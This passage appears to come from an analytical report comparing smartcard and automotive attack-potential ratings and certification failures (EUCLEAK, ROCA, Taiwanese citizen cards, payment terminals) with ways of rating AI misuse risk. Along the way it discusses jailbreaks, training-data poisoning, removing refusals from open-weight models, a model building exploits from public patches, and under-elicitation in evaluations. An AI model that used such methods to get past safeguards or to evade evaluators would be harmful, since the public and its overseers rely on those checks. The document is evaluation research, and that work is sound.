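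The slides also outline three levels of resistance. At the low level, attacks involve limited time, public tools and little expertise on the target. Medium-level attacks also involve limited time, but they take significant expertise and tools the attacker has made or adapted. Advanced attacks take significant time, high expertise and a deep understanding of how the software works. The outline includes no point values, and for now the group describes typical attackers' work in words, much as AI companies do in their safety policies.

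### Cars

ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example points table, and manufacturers may use other values. Engineers use the total to rate how feasible an attack is. In the example, a total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. Engineers then combine this rating with the possible harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

The patient amateur and the well-equipped team tied at 29 points on the smartcard table. On this table, the amateur's attack scores 20 points and the team's 25, assuming that both have unlimited access and the amateur finishes within six months. The levels are in the same order in both tables, and the difference comes from the new numbers and the missing row for samples.

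Industry experts have complained about the method. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that it gives inconsistent and often unrealistic results, and that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. To see how large such effects could be, Breier and Hou rated four attacks on car electronics without special countermeasures. A "first attacker" has to develop the attack, while a follower repeats a published one.

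| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower who owns the car | Follower in a workshop | Follower without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data through an open debugging port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Disturbing the voltage during an authorisation check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Measuring power use to recover a key | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
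| Disturbing a software check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The electromagnetic attack receives all four ratings, although the car's electronics are the same in every column. Publication alone lowers the score by 16 points, because the time needed falls from several months to less than a week. That drop is larger than the width of the high, medium or low band, which are 14, 6 and 5 points wide. The assumed access changes the score by up to another 10 points. If the possible harm is major, the risk value for this attack ranges from 1 to 4.

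Much of this comes from how the table scores time. An attack that takes up to a month scores 4 points, and one that takes up to six months scores 17. An analyst who changes an estimate from four weeks to five therefore adds 13 points, more than the medium and low bands combined. Smaller steps would reduce the jump but would not resolve the disagreement about which attacker to assume.

Breier and Hou answer that question with fixed rules. Analysts should normally rate the follower, assume the widest access that any relevant attacker has, and credit the manufacturer with resistance only when there is evidence of it. In one example, an attacker tries to extract keys from a security module. Without evidence of resistance, the attack scores 8 points and the risk value is 5. With a relevant evaluation summary from the supplier, the attack scores 27 points and the risk value is 2.

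The evidence for these rules is limited. Breier and Hou chose the factor levels themselves from published attacks and did not test whether different analysts would reach the same ratings. Their calculations also apply only to the standard's example values. But the size of the effect doesn't depend on precise judgements, because the time steps alone are wide enough to cause it. The same could happen with AI if a rating gave many points for the time needed to find an attack.

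### Dropping elapsed time

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) uses the car standard to rate published attacks on the cameras of self-driving vehicles and the software that interprets their images. Most of the attacks exploit physical characteristics of the hardware, which the researchers thought distorted the meaning of elapsed time, so they excluded it.

They also replaced the window of opportunity with the distance from which an attack works. An attack that works from up to 100 metres away scores no points, while one that works only within 10 centimetres scores 10. A remote attack on the software also scores 10, because the attacker would first have to break into another part of the vehicle. For knowledge, an attack scores no points if it needs no inside information about the system, 5 if it needs some, and 11 if it needs full knowledge.

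These changes are sensible for cameras, but Kühr and colleagues removed the time factor, worth up to 19 points, and kept the standard's bands. Under the standard, an attack that takes more than six months gets all 19 points and can never be rated highly feasible. In their version, the same attack can be rated highly feasible if it needs little else. This makes slow attacks look easier, and the ratings are no longer comparable with others under the same standard.

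The knowledge scale gives points for the same levels of access that people discuss for language models. Kühr and colleagues took its highest value, 11, from the car standard's level for strictly confidential information. They do not report testing whether full access to a neural network is as hard to obtain as a car maker's secret documents.

### Security scores for attacks on language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (December 2024), Mansour Bahar and Wazan ran a larger test of whether existing security scores can distinguish between attacks on language models. They rated 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, with CVSS and three other systems (DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC). The types included jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions, and poisoning, which corrupts its training.

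Three AI systems produced the scores, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged them and checked the reasoning. They then measured how much each factor varied between attacks. Several factors hardly varied at all:

- CVSS classed 55 of the 56 attacks as network attacks.
- SSVC recorded that a working demonstration existed for 53 of them.
- DREAD scores for damage were mostly 7, 8 or 9 out of 10.
- The median skill level in the OWASP system was generally 6 or 7, and usually varied by less than 10% within a type.

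A factor that has the same value for every attack adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help rank the attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for language models, and suggest adding success rates and finer levels of difficulty. A jailbreak that usually fails on the first attempt may succeed over many attempts.

The study probably overstates the problem. Averaging three sets of scores tends to reduce variation, and the researchers had checked the method on only nine known software flaws. Published research attacks may also really be similar, since someone has already made each of them work. And the overall CVSS scores did sometimes differ, ranging from 5.3 to 9.3 out of 10 within the eight poisoning attacks.

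More encouragingly for the smartcard method, the CVSS factor that varied most was attack complexity, which is the closest to effort. The scoring systems mostly measure severity, including damage to confidential data or a working service, and many of those factors don't apply to a jailbreak. A score based only on effort would avoid them, although the small variation in skill levels suggests it could have trouble measuring expertise.

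More recent work has added AI factors to the older scores. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, March 2026) presents a system for AI agents from the software security community OWASP. The system starts with a CVSS score and adjusts it with ten factors that can amplify an agent's risks. The document includes a statistical caveat about ordinal and interval scales, so the difficulty with adding ranks also applies to AI scores. Like CVSS, the system is meant to help organisations decide which risks to deal with first. It does not grade the effort an attacker needs.

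## What happens to a rating once an attack is known

In Breier and Hou's calculations, publication alone lowered the rating of an attack on a car's electronics by 16 points. Such drops are a problem for premise 6 of the case for adaptation, which is that a rating stays accurate long enough to be useful. Smartcard evaluators partly avoid this problem by assuming from the start that somebody will publish the attack.

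### What the first attacker passes on

The script in ENISA's rules saves the second attacker a lot of work. For example, one kind of attack disturbs a chip at the exact moment it checks a PIN. To find that moment, the first attacker may have to use measurements of the chip's power consumption to work out how its hardware or software behaves. The script gives the moment and the place on the chip to disturb, so the second attacker may only have to measure time accurately.

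Evaluators assign the exploitation points as if this script were public, even if it is still secret. ENISA concedes that this is pessimistic, because criminals may keep a method from their rivals, who then have to find it themselves.

The same assumption explains the rule that a shared master key earns no exploitation points. The script can include the key, so the second attacker has nothing to extract.

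### When a technique is no longer new

When an attacker invents a technique that also works on other products, ratings at first include the time and expertise it took to develop. The certification body eventually sets a date after which evaluators stop counting that development work. The Joint Interpretation Library's version of the rules uses the term "mature" for an attack past that date, and assigns JHAS, the hardware attacks subgroup, to keep the date the same across countries. ENISA's version omits the term and assigns that task to the EUCC scheme.

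For example, suppose an expert spends five weeks inventing a technique and five more days using it to break a particular chip. The identification phase takes over a month, which adds five points, and the expertise adds another five. Once the technique is mature, only the five days count, for two points. If a proficient attacker can now do that work with available tools, expertise also adds only two. The chip's rating drops by six points, enough to move it from 26 to 20 and from the Moderate band to Basic. Its exploitation points stay the same because that phase was already rated as if the attacker had a published script.

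Two equally well-protected chips can therefore get different ratings if one laboratory finishes shortly before the date and another shortly after. An AI version would need somebody to make the same decision about elicitation techniques, probably much more often. The AI Security Institute, for instance, got noticeably better results from one model in only two weeks.

### How one total hides the difference

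All three attacks below score 26 points. The second is Thiebeauld's example, and the other two are invented.

| Attack | Finding it | Repeating it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading out a master key that every card shares | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Extracting one card's key by measuring its power consumption | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Extracting one card's key through work that takes over a month per card | 12 | 14 | 26 |

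The first attack takes experts in several fields more than a month, with critical design information, over 100 samples and bespoke equipment. The third takes a proficient attacker with specialised equipment, who needs restricted information only the first time. All three products could pass at AVA_VAN.4. But once the attacks are public, the first product's whole system is open to anyone, while criminals attacking the third still need more than a month for each card.

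Supporters of the method can reply that evaluators should report the two subtotals separately. Evaluators already calculate both, but record them in a technical report that buyers don't see. Patel (2026), who worked at an American evaluation laboratory between 2019 and 2021, argues in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* that this is a general weakness of certification, since evaluators learn far more about a product than the certificate can express. A machine-readable certificate could include more of what they learn, though Patel is unsure whether buyers would read it.

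AI evaluators could publish both subtotals just as easily, which would solve the problem of the single sum. The second subtotal would still be hard to interpret, because the effort of repeating an attack depends on who controls the copies of the model.

### Downloaded models and hosted services

Repeating an attack on an open-weight model can be almost as easy as using a shared master key. Once somebody publishes a version of the model with the refusals removed, other people can download it.

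Developers who release a model's parameters permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, control who has access, improve its safeguards or withdraw it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

The developer of a hosted model keeps all of these options. If it learns of a way to get harmful help from the model, it can change the safeguards for every user at once, and the published script may stop working even for the person who wrote it. The benefit depends on how quickly the developer notices and reacts. Adjusting a filter might take hours or days, but the hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* allows itself a month.

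A method for misusing a model could be easy to repeat today but stop working next week, or it could stay easy to repeat for years. An exploitation score measures how much work it takes to repeat the method, but not how long the method will keep working. Smartcard evaluators seldom need to know how long an attack will last, because a card in somebody's wallet is much harder to change than a hosted service.

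A software company can reveal part of an attack by publishing the code for a security fix before users receive the update, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The model turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each.

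In smartcard terms, this reduces the effort of the identification phase. No attacker had shared instructions, but the model used the fixes to work out where to look and did work that would otherwise have needed a skilled person. A rating that gave many points for discovering such an attack would have been out of date as soon as the fix was public.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A rating for a hosted model can also lose much of its value without anyone finding a way past the safeguards. If another company releases an open-weight model with similar abilities, people who want harmful help can use that one instead. Researchers have estimated in several ways how long open-weight models take to match hosted ones.

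AISI compared models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average for the leading models released since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score.

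| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity overall | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
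| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

The two figures for Kimi show how much the date matters, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the delay since a capability first existed is probably longer.

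In cybersecurity, the gap between open-weight and closed models may be closing. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Its newer tests also probably understated the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it did little to tune them. But AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

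One of those closed models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong capabilities of this kind and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards.

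Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not yet announced that model six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release. Still, the limited release seems to have given defenders a head start of only months.

The later model may also be cheaper. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older closed models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched.

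Smartcard evaluators already adjust a rating when a related product on sale would help the attacker. An AI evaluator would also have to check every competitor's models, and check again after each major release. Otherwise the rating might be accurate for one model but a poor measure of how easily an actor could get the capability.

### Testing time and product life

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, and one to three for a product built on a chip that is already certified. Laboratories can depart from these figures if they give the certification body a reason. A whole Common Criteria evaluation takes longer, routinely months or years according to Patel. But a generation of cards lasts roughly three to five years, so the rating usually describes a product still in use.

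AI developers replace their models much faster. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was available by early June 2026 and Fable 5.1 followed twelve weeks later. By 3 December, Fable 5.2 was the leading model. One person testing Fable 5 for three months would have finished after Fable 5.1 came out.

A larger team can shorten some tests but not all of them. In Hong's trial, the novices needed eight weeks in the laboratory, and more evaluators would not have made their cells grow faster. By the time some tests finish, the model tested will therefore no longer be the developer's best. The results may still be useful if customers can use the old model, though any price in them will gradually become too high as computing costs fall.

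### How the EUCC keeps certificates current

An EUCC certificate can last up to five years, or longer with a national authority's approval. During that time, the European Commission requires the certificate holder to watch for new weaknesses and publish a way for outsiders to report them. When the holder learns of a possible weakness, it must analyse the effect on the product, including a new attack potential calculation where applicable. If attackers can exploit the weakness, the holder reports this to the certification body, which informs the national authority.

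The certification body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days while the holder deals with a problem, and the national authority can extend the suspension to a maximum of one year. The certificate technically remains valid, but the holder must tell its customers about the suspension. National authorities also check at least 4% of certificates each year, so they do not rely entirely on holders to report problems.

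A product may become easier to attack even if its developer changes nothing. The European Commission's procedure for this is re-assessment, in which the original laboratory repeats the parts of the evaluation that new threats might affect and reuses the other results. Under the Commission's December 2025 amendment, if the re-assessment is successful, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. Otherwise, it withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. Re-assessment starts only when someone requests it, so a rating can fall behind known attacks in the meantime.

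AI evaluators would need a similar procedure. When users get better tools or can afford longer runs, they can do more with the same model. Evaluators would miss this if new tests were required only when the developer changed the model.

### Patches and constant updates

When a developer changes a certified product, the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. Minor changes require only a maintenance report, while major ones require re-evaluation. The European Commission gives repairing an exploitable weakness as an example of a major change. Several minor changes can count as a major one if together they significantly affect security.

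According to Patel, users who install a security patch no longer have the certified version, while those who wait for the new certificate keep using a product with a known weakness.

The EUCC has a partial solution. A developer can have its patching procedure assessed as part of the original certification. If the developer later confirms a critical weakness, it can release the patch immediately and must send it to the laboratory within five working days. The re-evaluation then takes place while customers already use the corrected product.

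This works for occasional patches, but Patel doubts that the certification model suits software that changes weekly or daily. Machine-learning components make the problem worse because every change to their parameters creates a new version. Patel considers two alternatives but thinks neither is ready for use. Certifiers could approve the process that produces the software and test a sample of versions, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change.

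For a hosted AI model, the second alternative would mean certifying the stable parameters and leaving out the filters and account checks, which change. The certificate would be easier to maintain but much less informative about what an outsider could do, because much of the effort of misusing such a model comes from getting past those filters and checks.

### Testing again after release

Some AI companies' policies commit them to a second assessment once safeguards are in place. That assessment is tied to the developer's own work on safeguards, so it would not necessarily catch a method that somebody discovers a year later.

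The continued measurement in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* goes further, because new evidence triggers a response, much as it does in an EUCC re-assessment. But the developer does the measuring, whereas the European Commission requires an independent laboratory and certification body.

Re-testing promptly is most useful for hosted models, because the developer can act on a bad result. A smartcard issuer can do less, since withdrawing a certificate does not disable the cards already in use. The issuer can still stop buying the product and gradually replace those cards. With an open-weight model, defenders can use a bad result as a warning and the developer can take it into account in the next release, but neither can remove the copies people have already downloaded.

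## Certified products that were broken, and what the ratings missed

A rating can go out of date when somebody publishes an attack, but it can also be wrong on the day the certification body issues it, if the laboratory missed an easier attack. The seventh premise of the case for adaptation is that evaluators find the easiest attack, and several certified products have failed in ways that test that premise.

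### Why a score is only an upper limit

Suppose a laboratory finds three attacks on a card, which score 44, 38 and 33 points. The lowest score sets the rating, so the card gets a High rating. If there is a fourth attack that needs only 22 points and nobody in the laboratory thinks of it, the rating is too high, even though the laboratory scored the other three correctly.

Write *F* for the attack paths the laboratory found, *A* for all the paths that exist, and *s*(*p*) for the score of path *p*. Then:

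lowest *s*(*p*) in *F* ≥ lowest *s*(*p*) in *A*

Every path in *F* is also in *A*, so the easiest attack overall can't be harder than the easiest one found. More searching can lower the laboratory's result but never raise it. As long as the laboratory scores each path correctly, its result is an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs.

A buyer wants assurance that any successful attack would take at least a certain amount of effort. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate is a claim of this kind, and the evidence for it is that skilled people searched for an easier attack and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched, for how long and in which parts of the product, but the score includes none of these details.

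The four failures below had different causes.

| Product | Made public | Approval | Scale | What the evaluators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon security chips (EUCLEAK) | 2024 | Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.4 or 5 | About 80 evaluations | A previously unpublished attack |
| Infineon chips that generate RSA keys (ROCA) | 2017 | Common Criteria, high assurance levels | About 750,000 Estonian identity cards, among other products | An unknown mathematical weakness |
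| Taiwan's citizen cards | 2013 | FIPS 140-2, Level 2 | 184 broken keys among more than two million | A known kind of fault, too rare to show up in a few samples |
| Two payment terminals | 2008 | Visa; for one of them, also the UK banking industry | Two of the most popular models in the UK | A simple attack that the requirements covered |

### EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw in a cryptographic library that Infineon, a German chip maker, supplies with many of its security chips. The flaw allowed someone with a few minutes' physical access to a device to extract its secret signing key. Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device people use to prove their identity when logging in to websites.

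The flaw had existed for about 14 years, and from 2010 to 2024 the affected chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Laboratories tested the TPMs, which help a computer start up securely, at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5.

Each signature uses a fresh random number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent key. The time taken by one step in Infineon's calculation varied slightly with the number, which affected the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised the number during this step, but too weakly.

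Roche believes that nobody had shown such an attack on this algorithm before, and quotes a 2020 paper by other researchers that describes the algorithm as considered safe. The attack path was therefore unknown, at least publicly. But variable timing is a familiar warning sign in cryptographic software, and the laboratories could read the source code, so they could have questioned the design without knowing how to exploit it.

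The search also took longer than a laboratory would normally have. Roche did much of the early analysis at the beginning of 2022, got a negative result with a first version of the attack in spring 2023, and closed the project that summer. The project reopened in early 2024, and the attack succeeded on the YubiKey on 5 April. There were long pauses, so the total effort was less than two years. But a laboratory with the three months that ENISA suggests might well have stopped at the negative result and counted it as evidence of resistance.

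Roche had practised on an inexpensive Feitian smartcard that contained a similar Infineon chip and let the user choose the keys. In ENISA's terms, this was a sibling product.

The smartcard table gives a rough idea of how difficult the attack was. The entries below are reconstructed from Roche's description and are not an official rating.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
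|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month | 5 | Under one day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Product knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 13 | | 9 |

The total of 22 is in the Enhanced-Basic band, which is enough for AVA_VAN.3 but well below the 31 points that AVA_VAN.5 requires. It would fall to 18 with standard equipment in both phases. Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000, and Roche considers the better oscilloscope, which cost about €30,000 more, unnecessary.

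A developer could also argue for a higher score. Counting experts in two fields, more than four months of discovery, and two weeks of expert work for each repetition would bring the total to 30. Adding two points for working out that the Feitian card could be used in place of the YubiKey would make it 32. The same published attack could therefore be rated anywhere from Basic to High, depending on how the parties settled a few entries.

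The two-week figure comes from the security company NCC Group, whose hardware team reproduced the attack in late 2024, partly with equipment it had made itself (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). The team worked from Roche's report, so the difference between two years and two weeks gives some idea of how much time a publication can save the next attacker. An attacker who also had Roche's software would presumably need less time.

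### How the companies and certifiers responded

Roche told the companies and the French and German authorities about the flaw in April 2024, more than four months before publishing it. Yubico acknowledged within a week that its whole YubiKey 5 series was affected. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the change in May, but customers can't update the keys they already have. Feitian replied that it had updated the card years earlier and that its current products were not affected.

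Infineon had a working patch by July. The company neither confirmed nor denied Roche's suspicion that all Infineon security chips that use the library were vulnerable. Roche had shown the full attack on two products and found signs of the same weakness in newer Infineon chips, but had not tested passports or other government documents.

The BSI, Germany's certification authority, announced in September that the German identity card was safe. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the BSI later certified three Infineon TPMs with updated software, because the affected products met the security criteria only with the update. This suggests that the BSI considered the attack within reach of the assumed attacker, whatever its exact score. The BSI added that some products could be updated, while the owners of others might have to manage the risk another way.

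A product may still be useful even if its rating was seriously wrong. NinjaLab still advises people to use an affected key rather than no key, because these keys mainly protect against fake login pages, and few criminals will take someone's key to a laboratory.

### Why 80 evaluations were weaker evidence than they seem

If 80 laboratories had each searched independently with a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one would have found it is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. With a 1% chance each, it is about 55%. Either each evaluation had a very small chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations were far from independent.

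The second explanation is probably at least part of the answer. Many of the evaluations covered successive versions of the same few chip families, and certification rules let laboratories reuse earlier results for parts that have not changed. Evaluators who follow the same guidance and know the same published attacks also tend to overlook the same things. A buyer might have taken each certificate in a long list as new evidence, but many probably repeated an earlier judgement.

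AI evaluations could have the same weakness. If five organisations test a model with the same benchmark and similar software, five reassuring results may provide little more evidence than one.

### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

Seven years before EUCLEAK, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a different flaw, now known as ROCA, in an Infineon library.

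An RSA public key is the product of two large prime numbers, and it is secure only if nobody can work out which two. To save time, Infineon's software chose primes with a special structure, which left far fewer possibilities than there should have been. An attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the card. Breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most about 100 years on one processor core, or under four days on 10,000 rented cores.

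Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the affected chip. Residents used them to sign contracts and deal with the government online. In November 2017 the authorities suspended the cards' certificates until their holders updated them.

Infineon said that nobody had known of a mathematical weakness in the method and that certification had not revealed one. This fits the diagnosis of an unknown path, and Patel uses ROCA as the main example of a limit that affects even the deepest evaluations. The laboratories had claimed that the chips resisted attackers of High potential, but a new mathematical attack broke them. Once the attack was public, the smartcard factors would also have given the chips little credit for resisting it, since repeating it requires no samples, secret documents or laboratory instruments.

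ROCA was a strong reason to examine Infineon's cryptographic software closely, but EUCLEAK, a flaw in a library for a different kind of cryptography, went unnoticed for almost seven more years.

### Taiwan's citizen cards

Taiwan's government issued smartcards that generated their own RSA keys with a built-in source of random numbers. In *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013), Bernstein, Chang and colleagues examined more than two million of the cards' public keys and broke 184 of them. Of these, 103 shared a prime factor with another key, which should almost never happen, and the other 81 had less obvious flaws.

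The cards' makers advertised certification under FIPS 140-2, the American standard for cryptographic products. This standard doesn't use attack potential, so the case isn't evidence of a wrong score, but it does show how a laboratory could miss a rare fault. Only about one key in 11,000 was broken. If the faults were spread evenly, a laboratory that generated one key on each of 100 cards would have had less than a 1% chance of finding a broken key. The researchers found the problem by comparing the cards with one another, which was possible only after the government had issued them in large numbers.

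Poor random numbers were a well-known danger in 2013, and testing them was within the scope of certification. The evaluators missed the problem because a few good samples don't rule out rare bad ones. An AI model may similarly comply with only one harmful request in 100,000. Evaluators who try a few thousand requests will probably miss this, but some of the model's millions of users will encounter it.

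### The payment terminals

In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson describe an attack on two of the most popular British payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought on eBay. They found that someone with basic technical skills could tap the unencrypted data passing between card and terminal and use it to make a fake card. The basic tool was a paper clip, and the recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds.

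The requirements explicitly covered devices that capture a customer's PIN. According to Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation*, tampering with a single terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000. The attack was therefore in scope and of a known type, so somebody either missed it or greatly overrated its difficulty. Outsiders can't tell which, because the evaluation report is secret.

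The Ingenico terminal had been "Common Criteria evaluated" but not certified. A licensed laboratory had tested it for APACS, the British banks' trade association, but GCHQ, the government's certification body, had never reviewed the work and did not know about the device. *Thinking Inside the Box*, the full study, called both the tamper-proofing and the certification process unsatisfactory.

Drimer and colleagues told the organisations involved in November 2007 and published their findings in February 2008. APACS and Verifone, which owned the Dione brand, refused to name the laboratories or release the reports, and Ingenico didn't reply. APACS would not withdraw its approval, and the terminals stayed in use. The banking industry argued that the attacks would not harm cardholders, although criminals were already using tampered terminals.

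### Laboratories chosen and paid by developers

The developer normally chooses the laboratory and pays for its work. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that this encourages developers to pick a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. As a safeguard, a government body reviews the report and can revoke the laboratory's licence. Murdoch et al. knew of no case in which a licence had been revoked, and laboratories with high standards complained to them of losing business.

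Governments may also have reasons not to challenge a laboratory's findings. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that a French proposal for digital tachographs was insecure. France then had an English laboratory evaluate its requirements. According to Anderson and Fuloria, Britain accepted the result, despite some harm to road safety, because rejecting it would have undermined confidence in its own evaluation system.

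Certification may attract dishonest applicants. A 2006 study that Anderson and Fuloria cite found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen ones. A dishonest operator gains more from looking trustworthy than an honest one does, and buying the seal was cheaper than running an honest site.

Incentives matter most where the rules leave evaluators some discretion. Functional tests come with detailed instructions, but Patel notes that no instructions can be written for finding an unknown flaw. How thoroughly evaluators search depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time they have left, so a laboratory can follow every rule and still miss flaws that a deeper search would have found.

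It is hard to know how much this conflict of interest contributed to the four failures. Nothing in the published accounts of EUCLEAK or ROCA suggests that a laboratory was lenient with Infineon, and academic researchers and criminals without that conflict apparently missed the same flaws for years. The terminals are a stronger case, because nobody could hold to account an anonymous laboratory whose report was secret.

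Government testing avoids the conflict of interest but can be slow. Before Common Criteria, engineers at the US National Security Agency evaluated products themselves. Developers needed a government sponsor, the process often took two or three years, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market.

### Parts that nobody tested

A thorough evaluation can leave out the part of a product that is vulnerable. The IBM 4758, a device that stores cryptographic keys for banks, was certified at FIPS 140's highest level after a demanding evaluation of its physical defences. The evaluation left out the software that controlled how bank staff could use the keys, and researchers found a way to extract keys through that software. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers had not known that the certificate covered only the hardware.

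The developer strongly influences what the evaluation covers. Patel describes security targets that assign functions such as password checking to the product's environment, so evaluators can assume those functions work. Each exclusion may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. Prescribed tests also tend to check one requirement at a time, so they can miss flaws that arise only when two features interact.

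Industry can also influence which attacks a standard covers. High-security locks in the United States had to resist picking for a set time, but the standards didn't mention "bumping", a quick technique that opened many of these locks. Anderson and Fuloria say the manufacturers had in effect written the standards and tested against threats they could handle fairly easily. Smartcard developers also help write their own rules, but their list of attacks is much more demanding.

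Common Criteria itself has gaps. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, rewrote the standard as an argument that a product is adequately secure, then looked for weak steps. They found 121 problems, 60 of which involved missing or inadequate evidence. At the higher levels, for example, tests had to reach every part of the design, but nobody had to measure how much of the code they exercised. The count is partly subjective, since one researcher without particular security expertise did the analysis, and it didn't cover the separate evaluators' manual.

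Secrecy makes gaps harder to notice. The smartcard industry publishes a general list of attack methods but shares its more detailed examples only among laboratories, developers and authorities. This is reasonable, because a full catalogue would save criminals a lot of work, but it also means outside researchers can't point out what is missing. Keeping evaluation reports secret is harder to justify. Murdoch and colleagues describe banks that relied on certification in fraud disputes with customers while withholding the reports that might have revealed its limits.

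A list of failures can't show how often evaluations work, because failures make the news, while flaws that a laboratory finds and a developer fixes before release usually don't. Patel's survey is qualitative and makes no claim about how common each kind of failure is. The alternatives to certification are also not obviously better. Stewart Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a report for Microsoft, calls standards backed by testing "at best a partial success", but also the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found in sixty years.

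### Under-elicitation as the same error

When evaluators get an AI model to complete a harmful task, the effort they spent is an upper limit on the effort needed. If they fail, either the model can't do the task or they didn't elicit its full capability, much as smartcard evaluators can miss an attack path.

Published comparisons suggest that the error can be large. The AI Security Institute got noticeably better performance from the same models by improving their tools and instructions, or by allowing them more tokens. On one molecular biology test, models working alone scored about twice as high as novices using them, so an evaluator who tested only the novices would have missed about half of what the models could do.

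Each of these results compares one attempt with a better one, but nobody knows what the best possible attempt would achieve, so the full error could be larger. The error may also be growing, since newer models keep improving at token budgets where older ones had levelled off. An evaluator who used the same budget every year would underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss hardly improved its cybersecurity scores. This could mean either that the evaluators were already close to the model's limit or that their methods were missing something. Roche's negative result in 2023 was also ambiguous, and a year later it turned out to reflect the limits of the method rather than the security of the chip.

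Smartcard evaluators at least have a list of known attacks to work from. Patel points out that nobody can specify the typical failures of machine-learning components in advance, so they have to be discovered, and the search has no natural end.

AI developers also have more mixed incentives than card makers. A low score on a weapons test is convenient for them, because a high one may require expensive safeguards. But they compete on coding and scientific ability, so they want to find out how well their models can perform at both. Under-elicitation is probably a bigger concern for harmful skills that have no market, such as planning an attack with a pathogen.

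### Outside auditors for AI companies

AI developers have a similar influence over the outsiders who assess them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers that give assessors confidential information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what gets published. Standards for these assessments are only beginning to emerge, whereas smartcard laboratories must at least follow an established method.

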